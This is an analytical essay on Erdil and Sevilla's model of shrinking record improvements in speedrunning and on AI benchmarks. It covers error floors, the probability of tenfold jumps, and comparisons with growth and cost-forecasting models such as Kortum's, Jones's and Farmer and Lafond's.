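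There is a theoretical reason to expect both forms. Improvements might follow a power law while a contest attracts far more effort than its difficulty requires, then switch to exponential decay when that surplus runs out. But when Erdil and Sevilla fitted an equation for this idea to the speedrunning data, the equation did poorly.

### How β determines whether there is a floor

The exponent β determines whether an endless series of typical improvements would eventually bring an error rate to zero or leave it above some floor. If the first improvement has size A, the t-th has a typical size of A × t^β. We can group the improvements after the first into the second and third, the fourth to seventh, the eighth to fifteenth, and so on. Each group has twice as many improvements as the previous one, and their values of t are about twice as high, so each improvement is about 2^β times as large. The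 group's total is therefore about 2 × 2^β, or 2^(1+β), times the previous group's total.

If β is −1, this factor is 1, so every group adds as much as the last and the total grows without limit. If β is −0.573, the factor is 1.34, and each group adds about a third more than the last. But if β is −1.3, the factor is 0.81. Each group then adds about a fifth less than the last, and the total is finite for the same reason that 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

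In speedrunning, the total is the reduction in the logarithm of the record time. If it is finite, the record approaches a time above zero; if it grows without limit, the record approaches zero. Erdil and Sevilla reach the same result by replacing the sum with an integral, which gives

log R_T = log R₁ − A(T^(β+1) − 1)/(β + 1)

after T records. When β is below −1, the term containing T shrinks to nothing and the record approaches R₁ × exp(A/(β+1)). The reasoning for benchmarks is the same except that the total is a fall in log-odds, so a finite total leaves the error rate above zero. Exponential decay always gives a finite total, however slow it is.

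The table continues the example of a benchmark that starts at 50% error. All three columns have the same first improvement. The first column uses the fitted exponent, and the other two use invented exponents for comparison.

| Improvements so far | Power law, β = −0.573 | Power law, β = −1.3 | Exponential, each 77% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% | 42.6% | 40.7% |
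| 4 | 36.2% | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 29.7% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 34.1% | 28.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 30.2% | 28.3% |

### The argument that benchmarks were far from saturation

The speedrunning exponent is so close to −1 that Erdil and Sevilla could not say whether a typical game has a floor. The exponent for AI benchmarks, −0.57, is well above −1. They thought most benchmarks probably had some minimum error that no system could avoid, so they inferred that AI systems were still far from that minimum, rather than that error rates could fall to zero. On their reading, the slowdown they would expect near the minimum had not yet appeared in the data.

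Exponential decay is a serious problem for this inference. In the table, the fitted power law and the exponential series differ by less than a percentage point after four improvements, but the exponential series has a floor at 28% and the power law has none. Most of the benchmark series contain only about four improvements. If these data cannot distinguish the two forms of decay, we cannot infer from them that a floor is far away.

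The speedrunning data also show how unreliable an exponent estimated from short series can be. On the first ten records in each category, the average β was −1.297, with a confidence interval entirely below −1, which would have suggested that the typical game had a floor. On the first 50 records, the estimate rose to −0.934 and the evidence for a floor disappeared. The short speedrunning series exaggerated the slowdown, so the AI benchmarks might have been even further from saturation than they seemed. But an exponent that changes this much as records are added is a poor basis for predicting what happens near the end of a series.

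Missing records could create the opposite error, making improvements appear to shrink much more slowly than they do. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Papers with Code held only about a third of published record results. If a series lacks its first four improvements, the fifth becomes the first and the sixth becomes the second. The fifth and sixth differ little in size, so a series with a true exponent of −1.3, which implies a floor, would appear to have one of about −0.35.

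A benchmark that has reached its floor also stops producing records. The model counts records but does not include the time between them, so a benchmark that has been stuck for three years looks the same as one whose latest record came yesterday. Ott and colleagues used the same database to study progress over calendar time and concluded that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approach saturation. They sorted 1,079 performance curves by shape. Scores rose steadily in 460, rose early and then reached a long plateau in 378, and stayed nearly flat for a while before rising sharply in 241.

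These benchmarks may have plateaued before reaching their limits. The researchers scaled each curve from its first result to its last, so a benchmark on which the error rate fell from 60% to 50% and stayed there would count as a plateau, with half the answers still wrong. As they acknowledge, progress can also stall because methods stop improving or people lose interest in the benchmark. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither establishes how much room for improvement remained in 2021.

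### Evidence about floors on particular benchmarks

Wrong answers in a test set are one reason to expect a floor on error rates, since even a perfect system would appear to make mistakes. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets, with a figure of 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. On the fitted path from 50% error, reaching 3.3% would take about 110 median improvements, or about 35 improvements of average size. No series in the AI data was nearly that long. This suggests that benchmarks with high starting error rates were far from the limit set by their labels. Benchmarks that started with low error rates could have been much closer to it.

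The labels in some test sets are considerably worse. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) compares ImageNet with benchmarks derived from it, using images on which two AI models agreed about the label. It estimates that the rate of labelling error is 1.7 to 5.8 times higher in the derived sets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models on an image benchmark were on images suspected of having wrong labels. Much of these models' remaining error may therefore not be real.

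However, the share of wrong labels is only a rough guide to the floor. Models can learn systematic labelling mistakes from their training data and reproduce them in the test, as *BigO(Bench)* notes. They then get credit for wrong answers, so their measured error rate can fall below the share of wrong labels.

Another approach is to fit a curve to the best scores so far and see whether it levels off. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this for five language-model benchmarks. The fitted curves level off at 94% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at 92% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. Straight lines fit better for the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, so the paper finds no ceiling for them. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the estimated ceiling is 104%, which is impossible. Each curve is fitted to only seven to ten points. The evidence for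 a ceiling is clear on GPQA Diamond, but on MMLU the levelling curve fits barely better than a straight line.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models score too close together to separate reliably and are near the best performance yet observed. This definition does not require estimating a floor. By this standard, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were highly saturated.

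That count depends heavily on how the study estimates noise. The estimate uses the square root of the number of questions so that very large test sets don't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90%, and the fifth-best scores 88%. The study's index of saturation, which runs from 0 to 1, is then 0.94, or "very high". Using the full number of questions would make it 0.13, or "low". The order of the benchmarks was similar under both methods, but fewer than a fifth stayed in the same category. The study also covers different benchmarks from a later period, so it does not refute a claim about 2021. It does suggest that any claim about how far benchmarks are from saturation should give a date and define saturation.

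### Trend breaks and the limits of the data

Erdil and Sevilla noticed that a few speedrunning series changed suddenly from slow to faster progress. They left these trend breaks out of the model because there were too few to study, and none of the 25 series seemed to have more than one. They had tried hidden Markov models, in which a series can switch between unobserved phases, but these did no better than a simple regression. The equation therefore assumes that each series follows a single trend. If progress accelerated for good, the model would treat the acceleration as a run of unusually large residuals.

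The restriction to bounded metrics also excludes many measures of AI, such as game scores and the length of tasks a system can complete. The fit doesn't show whether improvements on these measures shrink at the same rate.

Anyone updating the model would first have to decide what counts as a continuous series. According to Coursera, Papers with Code closed in July 2025, though its data are still public. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of data on AI progress, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and that testing methods changed over time. A higher score on a revised benchmark could reflect a better system, an easier test, or both.

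### Later work on records

The closest successor, *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026), studies when records occur rather than how large they are. It covers 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks from Papers with Code, and measures the wait for a new record by the number of attempts. Records tended to come in short bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait was likely to be.

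Yin and Wang explain this with a model that combines entirely new solutions with small refinements of the current best one. A successful refinement moves the search to another component of the solution, where further gains may be easy to find, so one record often leads to several more. The model predicts that records will come faster when people can see and build on the best solution. In a series of programming competitions, phases with public solutions produced about 2.3 times as many records as phases with secret ones. A burst of records need not contain any large improvement, and Yin and Wang do not estimate how large the improvements are.

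Epoch AI's later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve, from near 0% on benchmarks that are much too hard for it to near 100% on those that are much too easy. If the curve is logistic, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds, the scale used in the earlier study. This method also makes no allowance for an error floor, since scores can approach 100%.

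The original equation applies directly to the NanoGPT speedrun, an AI contest similar enough to video-game speedrunning. Researchers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. In the records listed in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), the first nine improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes. By February 2026 the record was 96.8 seconds, and *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system for scientific research cut it by another 1.6 seconds.

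No one appears to have published a fit of the equation to these records. A simple least-squares line through the first nine improvements gives a β of −0.56, almost the same as the estimate for AI benchmarks. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 0.1, so these nine improvements cannot show whether the training time has a floor.

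## How often that model expects a large jump

Erdil and Sevilla's model predicts the typical size of the next improvement and how far the actual size is likely to differ from it. From this, they concluded that sudden large improvements on AI benchmarks are rare but possible. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI wrote that improvements more than ten times as large as recent ones happen one time in fifty, while Erdil and Sevilla wrote "at most" that often in the paper. Erdil and Sevilla published only a few figures on this point, so the others below are new calculations from their coefficients.

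### From the residuals to once in fifty

In the fit to AI benchmarks, the residuals have a variance of 1.16, or a standard deviation of 1.08. They are natural logarithms, so one standard deviation is a factor of e^1.08, or about 2.9. Roughly two-thirds of improvements should be between a third of the median and three times the median, and 95% should be between an eighth of the median and eight times the median. On an average benchmark that starts at 50% error, a first improvement at the bottom of this 95% range would cut the error rate to 49.4%, and one at the top would cut it to 15%.

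The probability that an improvement is more than k times the median is

P(more than k times the median) = 1 − Φ(log k / 1.08)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. For a tenfold jump, log k is 2.30, which is 2.14 standard deviations. The probability is about 1.6%, or 1 in 61. A hundredfold jump is 4.27 standard deviations above the median and has a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

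Erdil and Sevilla used rounder numbers. They took the standard deviation to be 1, so two standard deviations correspond to a factor of e², or 7.4, which they described as an order of magnitude. A normal variable is more than two standard deviations above its mean 2.3% of the time, which they rounded to once in fifty. With the unrounded standard deviation, improvements of more than 7.4 times the median should occur about once in 32 records, and those of more than ten times the median about once in 61, so their estimate of once in fifty lies between the two.

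The spread is an estimate, and if the residuals are normal, a rough 95% interval for it implies that between 1 in 83 and 1 in 48 improvements are tenfold jumps. Estimates of the spread from short series might also be too low. In the speedrunning data, the first ten records in each category imply a tenfold jump about once in 200 improvements, but the first 50 imply one in 64. Most of the AI series have fewer than ten records.

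These figures compare each improvement with the median for its own benchmark. Benchmarks also differ in their typical improvement, and a forecaster who knows nothing about a new benchmark has to start from the overall average. Adding that uncertainty to the spread raises the chance of a tenfold surprise to about 1 in 41.

A tenfold jump is very large early in a series. The median first improvement on the average benchmark lowers the error rate from 50% to about 45%. An improvement ten times as large on the log-odds scale lowers it from 50% to about 11%.

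Although such jumps are rare, a long series will probably contain one. If each record independently has a 1.6% chance of being a tenfold jump, the chance of at least one in 50 records is 1 − 0.984^50, or about 55%. In a series of four improvements, about the average length in the AI data, the chance is 6%.

If the median stays level, tenfold jumps make up 1.6% of improvements but contribute about 14% of the gain in log-odds. In Hanson's terms, this progress is moderately lumpy, since smaller improvements still supply most of the gain.

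### How much depends on the tail

The estimated chance of a hundredfold jump depends on the lognormal distribution holding far beyond most of the data. If it holds only up to ten times the median and larger improvements follow a power-law tail, the chance of a tenfold jump is still 1.6%. Beyond that size, doubling the jump halves the chance of exceeding it if the tail's exponent is 1, and divides the chance by four if the exponent is 2.

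| Improvement larger than | Lognormal | Power-law tail, exponent 2 | Power-law tail, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the median | 1 in 61 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 61 |
| 20 times | 1 in 370 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 120 |
| 50 times | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 310 |
| 100 times | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 610 |

With an exponent of 1, a hundredfold jump is about 170 times as likely as under the lognormal. The chance of seeing at least one in 50 records rises from about 0.05% to 8%. The once-in-fifty result is therefore consistent with enormous jumps being either a realistic possibility or almost impossible.

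An exponent of 1 gives a heavy tail even for a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) reports that the exponent is typically between 2 and 3. The paper defines the exponent by the density of the distribution, so that range corresponds to 1 to 2 in the table. At exactly 1, the average improvement is infinite, because rare jumps are so large that a longer series keeps raising the average. The change at tenfold would also be abrupt, because the fitted lognormal is falling there about as steeply as a power law with an exponent of 2.3, and it gets steeper further out. If the tail kept the slope it had at tenfold, a hundredfold jump would be about eight times likelier than under the lognormal, instead of the 170 times that an exponent of 1 gives.

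Erdil and Sevilla checked their distribution against the data. About 2% of the residuals were off by a factor of 7.4, which is what they expected from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. But this check can't distinguish the tails in the table, because they are identical up to ten times the median and so give the same share of improvements above 7.4 times. It doesn't test how quickly the chances fall beyond ten times the median, where the distributions separate.

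The check is also only approximate. With the unrounded spread, about 3% of improvements should be more than 7.4 times the median and another 3% less than a seventh of it. The paper doesn't say whether its 2% includes both unusually large and unusually small improvements. Either way, 2% is lower than the fitted spread implies, so the data give no sign that moderately large jumps are more common than the model predicts. Some shortfall is normal, because a fitted model tends to match its own data a little too closely.

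Looking at the largest residuals would be more informative. The fit used 967 improvements, of which about 16 should be above ten times the median. The expected number above 50 times the median is 0.14 under the lognormal, about three under the power law with an exponent of 1, and 0.6 with an exponent of 2. Finding none that large would be evidence against an exponent of 1, but not against an exponent of 2. Looking for hundredfold jumps would be less informative, because even with an exponent of 1, the data would contain none about a fifth of the time.

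Clauset and colleagues found the same difficulty in simulations. They drew samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, then tested whether a power law could explain each one. With 100 observations or fewer, the test typically could not rule out a power law for any of the three. The 16 or so improvements expected above tenfold are far too few for this test. Clauset and colleagues also warn that two distributions may fit the data equally well but give enormously different forecasts of rare events, such as major earthquakes.

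A finite test set can also make jumps in the tail of the distribution impossible to measure. A hundredfold first improvement from 50% error would leave fewer than one wrong answer in a billion. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the system would score 100%, and the result could not be used in the model because the log-odds of a zero error rate are infinite. A hundredfold jump later in a series would be easier to measure. After ten median improvements, the error rate is about 27%, and a hundredfold jump would cut it to about 0.2%. The absence of hundredfold jumps near the start of a series is therefore weak evidence that the tail is thin.

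### Large jumps measured in years

To compare these jumps with discontinuities in other technologies, we convert their size into years of earlier progress, as AI Impacts does. The conversion uses the average improvement rather than the median, because over time a series gains the average amount per record. With a variance of 1.16, the average is e^(1.16/2) ≈ 1.79 times the median.

Suppose a benchmark gets a new record every four months. This interval is an assumption, because the fit doesn't estimate the time between records. Three average improvements a year add up to 5.4 times the median improvement, so a jump ten times the median equals about 1.9 years of progress. Subtracting the four months since the last record leaves a discontinuity of about a year and a half, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

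Ten years of progress in one record would take an improvement of about 54 times the median. If the lognormal model is right, that happens about once in 9,000 records. (Subtracting the four months raises the improvement to 55 times the median, which happens about once in 10,000 records.) A hundred years of progress would take 536 times the median, which has a probability of about 1 in 360 million.

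These results depend heavily on the gap between records. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set successive records on its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of 53 days apart. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the models that have led since February 2024 stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. Individual benchmarks may go much longer without a record, because a model can raise the combined score without beating the best result on every test.

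The next table varies the gap and omits the small subtraction for elapsed time. The power-law column uses the exponent of 1 and the same past rate of progress as the lognormal.

| Time between records | Size of a ten-year jump | Chance per record, lognormal | Chance per record, power-law tail | Chance of a hundred-year jump, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 133 times the median | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 820 | 1 in 80 billion |
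| Four months | 54 times | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 360 million |
| One year | 18 times | 1 in 270 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1.3 million |

More frequent records make ten-year jumps rarer, even per calendar year, because ten years then contain more progress. Under the lognormal model, a ten-year jump on a given benchmark would occur on average about once in 47,000 years if records come every seven weeks, compared with once in 270 years if they come annually. The benchmark with more frequent records is also improving more than seven times as fast, so a low chance of a discontinuity is no reason to expect slow progress.

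The calculation treats the typical improvement as roughly constant, but in the model it shrinks. AI Impacts usually averages progress over a longer stretch of the series, and the larger early improvements raise that average. By the eleventh improvement, the average over the first ten is about 1.8 times the current pace. A ten-year jump would then have to be about 97 times the current median, and with four-month gaps the chance of one would fall from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 90,000. The result can therefore depend heavily on how much of the history a researcher includes.

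Real records don't arrive at fixed intervals either. The gaps in Epoch AI's list range from 16 to 104 days. Yin and Wang found that the number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the gaps will tend to lengthen unless people try more often. If records had been coming every four months and then stopped for three years, even a tenfold jump would not be a discontinuity, because it would make up only 1.9 of the three missing years of progress.

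### Limits of the once-in-fifty figure

A tenfold jump becomes smaller in absolute terms as a series goes on, because the median improvement shrinks. By the fiftieth improvement on the average benchmark, a jump of ten times the median is only slightly larger than the median first improvement. If the error rate started at 50% and fell by typical improvements until then, such a jump would take it from 9.4% to 7.7%. Under the model, this is as likely as a first improvement from 50% to 11%, although the two would differ greatly in practical importance.

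Erdil and Sevilla illustrate the same decline with a jump of fixed size. If the first improvement on a benchmark is 1 unit in log-odds, enough to reduce the error rate from 50% to 27%, they calculate that the chance of another one that large falls below 2% only after about 55 improvements. By then, the typical improvement would be about 0.135 units. Their unrounded coefficients give 48 instead of 55. The longest AI series had only 13 improvements, so both figures require extrapolating the fitted decay far beyond the data.

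The 56% chance of a tenfold jump in 50 records also depends on the model's assumption that one large residual doesn't make another more likely. If tenfold jumps always came in pairs, a series of 50 records would still contain 0.8 tenfold jumps on average, but the chance of seeing any would fall to about a third. Yin and Wang's finding that records come in bursts doesn't show whether large jumps cluster, because it concerns the timing of records, not their size.

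There is also reason to doubt that benchmarks improve independently of each other. Ott and colleagues found that large gains on language benchmarks clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that AI language ability may have received a boost while scores on those tests still had room to rise. They measured each gain as a share of a benchmark's total improvement, so their large gains need not be tenfold jumps.

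Suppose a general advance in AI improves 20 benchmarks at once, each by more than three times its median improvement. An improvement that large on one benchmark has a probability of about 15%. If the benchmarks were independent, the chance of all 20 would be about 1 in 10^16, but a single change in how the system works could produce all of them. The once-in-fifty figure applies to one improvement on one benchmark, so it can't be used to estimate how often such general advances happen.

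Large jumps on individual benchmarks can also be common without much general progress. If each of the 435 benchmarks in the AI data had three records a year, there would be about 21 tenfold jumps a year. Even ten-year jumps, which occur once in 9,000 records under the lognormal model, would happen on some benchmark about every seven years. Some of these jumps might come from methods that work on only one test.

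Finally, the model has no separate way to represent a trend break. Suppose the typical improvement on a benchmark permanently triples. Progress per record would be three times as fast, even if no single record were extraordinary. About one improvement in eight would exceed ten times the median predicted by the old trend, compared with one in 61 before the break.

Trend breaks were rare in the speedrunning data, but AI benchmarks may have more of them. Just over a fifth of the performance curves that Ott and colleagues classified were nearly flat before rising sharply. Each of these rises could be a single large improvement or a rapid run of ordinary ones. The shape of the curve alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, because both look steep over calendar time.

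## Other models: repeated draws and noisy trends

Erdil and Sevilla's equation describes how improvements shrink, but it doesn't model the attempts that produce them. A simpler model treats each attempt's score as a random draw from one fixed distribution. The record is the best score so far.

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum used this idea to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and a breakthrough is a technique that beats the best existing one. As technology advances, fewer samples succeed, so it takes more researchers to find the same number of breakthroughs. Jaime Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom used a similar model in 2022 to forecast athletic records.

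### Why records become rarer

After n attempts, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one is a record with probability 1/n. The average number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which *Extremes and Records* (2019) gives as approximately ln n + 0.58. The average is 5.2 records in 100 attempts, 7.5 in 1,000 and 14.4 in a million. Each further record takes about 2.7 times as many attempts in total.

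The shape of the distribution doesn't affect this result, as long as there are no ties, because only the order of the scores determines which attempts are records. A game with a hard minimum time and a technology with no limit would therefore produce records equally often.

Erdil and Sevilla illustrate the slowdown with an example. Suppose the current record is at the edge of the top 10% of the distribution. Each attempt has a one in ten chance of beating it, so a new record takes ten attempts on average. The successful attempt could fall anywhere in the top 10%, so the new record is on average at the edge of the top 5%, and beating that takes about 20 attempts.

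The wait more than doubles each time, because some records land much higher than the one in this example. If a new record reaches the top 0.1%, the next wait is about 1,000 attempts. Because the changes multiply, we average their logarithms. Each new record leaves a random fraction of the previous top share above it, and the natural logarithm of a fraction chosen evenly between 0 and 1 averages −1. Over a long series, each record therefore shrinks the share of better attempts by a factor of e, so the typical waits are about 10, 27, 74 and 201 attempts.

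Individual waits between records vary widely around this pattern. A record set on the 1,000th attempt has a 50% chance of still standing after the 2,000th and a 10% chance of still standing after the 10,000th. A long wait is therefore not a sign that a field has reached its limit.

### The conflict with real records

If people make attempts at a constant rate, the time between records should also grow by a factor of about e with each record. If the gap after the fifth record were one month, the gap after the tenth would be about 12 years. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps in speedrunning and on AI benchmarks were constant or at most grew slowly. They thought a glance at the data was enough to reject the model. The model may fit technology even worse. *On the Records* (Santa Fe Institute Postdocs, 2017) compared sports, games, biological evolution and technology, and found that only technology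 records tended to accelerate.

The number of speedrunning records is also evidence against the model. Under the model, a category with 50 records should have needed about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. If eight billion people each finished a run every minute for a century, they would make only about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts. The average AI benchmark in the data had between four and five records, which would take about 55 attempts. That number is plausible, so for most AI benchmarks the evidence against the model comes from the timing of the records.

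One way to save the model is to drop the assumption that attempts come at a constant rate. Records arrive steadily if the total number of attempts to date grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 5% a year, a given technology would get a new record about every 20 years, however long the search had already lasted. This is how Kortum could combine steady patenting with growing research.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) proposed a reason why the number of attempts might grow even faster. He treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. A recipe can include or omit each ingredient, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, and every new ingredient doubles the number. If researchers add ingredients at a constant rate, records also arrive at a constant rate, about 0.7 per ingredient. In Jones's full model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so records become more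 frequent.

The speedrunning figure is less absurd if it counts combinations of techniques instead of runs. Players could never make 3 × 10²¹ runs, but 71 techniques, each either used or left out, would give about that many combinations. Players would still have to search them without trying each one. Jones suggests that people quickly discard bad ideas, much as chess grandmasters find good moves among a vast number of possible lines.

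Erdil and Sevilla object that this fix makes the model too flexible. A researcher who can choose both the distribution of scores and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records, so a good fit explains little. Their objection is strong when nobody has counted the attempts, as in their own data, but weaker when independent evidence limits the choice. Jones, for example, tests his model against the number of patents.

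Records would also come more often if the scores spread out over time, a case Krug studied in *Records in a changing world*. If the scores have an upper limit that rises as they spread, the number of records grows as a power of the number of attempts, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. Better tools or more practice could have this effect, because they allow results that earlier attempts could never have reached.

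A higher rate of attempts doesn't explain why records come in bursts. If draws are independent, a record on one attempt doesn't change the chance of a record on the next. Yin and Wang count attempts instead of days, so a busy month alone can't explain a burst in their data. Their explanation, that one success makes easy refinements possible, requires later attempts to build on earlier ones.

### How the distribution determines the size of jumps

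The distribution of scores doesn't affect when records occur, but it determines how large the improvements are. The table compares three distributions, each with a current record of 50. Its last two columns give the chance that the next improvement is more than 10 or 100 times the median for that point in the series.

| Distribution of attempts | Next three records, on average | More than 10 times the median | More than 100 times |
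|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 100 | 75, 87.5, 93.75 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Exponential with mean 10 | 60, 70, 80 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Power-law tail with exponent 2 | 100, 200, 400 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 1,800 |

In the uniform case, the next record is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. On average, it closes half the remaining gap, so the steps shrink as records approach the limit.

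The exponential distribution has no upper limit. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) explains that it has no memory, which means that the margins by which scores beat any level have the same distribution as the scores themselves. If the average score is 10, the average margin is also 10, both for attempts that beat 50 and for attempts that beat 500.

With a power-law tail, the average size of the next improvement is proportional to the current record. If the exponent is 2, an attempt that beats 50 has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 100, and an attempt that beats 500 has the same chance of exceeding 1,000. On average, each new record is twice the previous one.

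Erdil and Sevilla's fitted model falls between the last two rows, with tenfold jumps once in 61 improvements and hundredfold jumps once in 100,000. But the comparison depends on the scale. The logarithms of the power-law scores follow an exponential distribution, and on that scale tenfold jumps occur once in 1,024 improvements. Similarly, if error rates are drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%, successive improvements shrink in percentage points but stay nearly the same average size in log-odds.

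#### Evidence about the tail from patents

If records arrive at a constant rate, steady productivity growth requires each improvement to be proportional to the current level, so Kortum needed a power-law tail. Jones showed that a thin tail can give the same growth if the number of attempts rises fast enough. Each improvement is then small, so improvements have to arrive more and more often.

The two models therefore make different predictions about patents, if a patent is an improvement on the best existing technique. Kortum's model implies a constant number of patents per year, which roughly matched his data. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 the United States granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them of American origin. Jones points out that in Kortum's model such a rise should have increased economic growth about eightfold, which did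 not happen.

Legal changes have made it easier to patent an idea, so the later figures may exaggerate the rise. Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which researchers identify by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980. These patent counts are moderate evidence that typical improvements are small across the economy, but they don't measure the size of the rarest improvements or separate out AI research.

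#### The link to power-law decay

Erdil and Sevilla also worked backwards to find a distribution of attempts that would produce power-law decay. Because each record shrinks the share of better attempts by a factor of e, the t-th record is typically at about the best e^−t of the distribution. If β = −1, close to the estimate for speedrunning, the t-th improvement has a typical size of A/t. The time achieved by the best share p of attempts is then

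Q(p) = Q(1/e) × (ln 1/p)^−A

This result follows if the logarithms of the attempts come from a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians often use to describe extreme values. The distribution makes very fast speedrunning times extremely rare. If A is 0.1 and 37% of attempts finish within 100 minutes, about 1 in 11,000 finish within 80 minutes, but only about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ finish within 70. Erdil and Sevilla note that Sevilla and Lindbloom had applied the Gumbel distribution to the records themselves instead of their logarithms, so those earlier results might need revision.

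The Gumbel model reproduces the typical improvement but predicts far fewer large ones. Late in a series, the improvements around each typical size follow an exponential distribution, so about 1 in 1,000 records would be an improvement ten times the typical size, compared with 1 in 64 under the fit to the first 50 speedrunning records.

### A trend with random shocks

Another approach ignores attempts and records and follows a technology's cost from year to year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

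yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock from a normal distribution with standard deviation K. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. Cost falls by about 10% in a typical year, but a fall of 22% or a rise of 5% is only one standard deviation away.

Shocks in this model are permanent. If a lucky year puts solar panels three years ahead of the trend, the best forecast is that they will stay three years ahead. An ordinary regression on time would instead forecast a return to the old trend.

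Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware and consumer goods, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, as if from various dates in the past. For each date, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes.

Under the model, the squared forecast error should grow in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, the typical error of a ten-year forecast should be five times that of a one-year forecast.

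Real errors grew at about this rate, but squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years each tended to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each new shock carry over into the following year, the model matched the errors well.

#### What counts as an ordinary surprise

A shock of size K equals K/|μ| years of progress. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates and ignores the correlation between successive years. A favourable surprise of at least two standard deviations happens in about one year in 44.

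| Technology | μ | K | Two-standard-deviation surprise | Chance of a ten-year surprise in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1 year of progress | Practically zero |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 2 years | Practically zero |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 3 years | 1 in 76 billion |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 8 years | About 1 in 160 |

Technologies that improve quickly also have larger shocks, but K is typically about three-quarters of μ, so a normal shock equals about a year of progress. In a fast-moving technology, even a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale would fall far outside the range the model predicts. But aluminium can have one fairly easily because its cost hardly falls in an ordinary year.

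Small shocks can still accumulate. Even if forecasters knew the trend in solar costs exactly, the standard error of a ten-year forecast would be about 6.4 years of progress. A technology can therefore end a decade far ahead of its trend without any discontinuity.

The near-zero chances also assume that K and μ are known. A forecaster who estimates them from only five yearly changes may have happened to see an unusually calm period. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the chance of a ten-year surprise with the solar estimates from 1 in 76 billion to about 1 in 540.

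Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, but moderately heavy ones would be hard to detect with their test. Forecasts based on five changes produce many large errors even if every shock is normally distributed, and these errors would obscure a few larger shocks. Requiring a clear fall in cost also tends to exclude technologies whose shocks are large relative to their trend, which are the most likely to have surprises equal to many years of progress. The equation does not model the several trend breaks in the data, but the measured errors include their effects.

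### If the number of attempts suddenly multiplies

The models differ most when research effort changes abruptly, as it might if AI systems started making the attempts. Suppose researchers have made 1,000 independent attempts and are adding 100 a year. They can expect 0.7 new records over the next decade. If they instead make 1,000 attempts a year, they can expect 0.7 in the first year and 2.4 over the decade. By the tenth year, new records are again as rare as they were just before the increase.

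The individual steps are no larger than before, because their size depends on the distribution and the current record, not on the pace of attempts. Ten times as many attempts in total would cut the remaining gap to a tenth in the uniform example, add about 23 points in the exponential example, and multiply the best score by about 3.2 in the power-law example.

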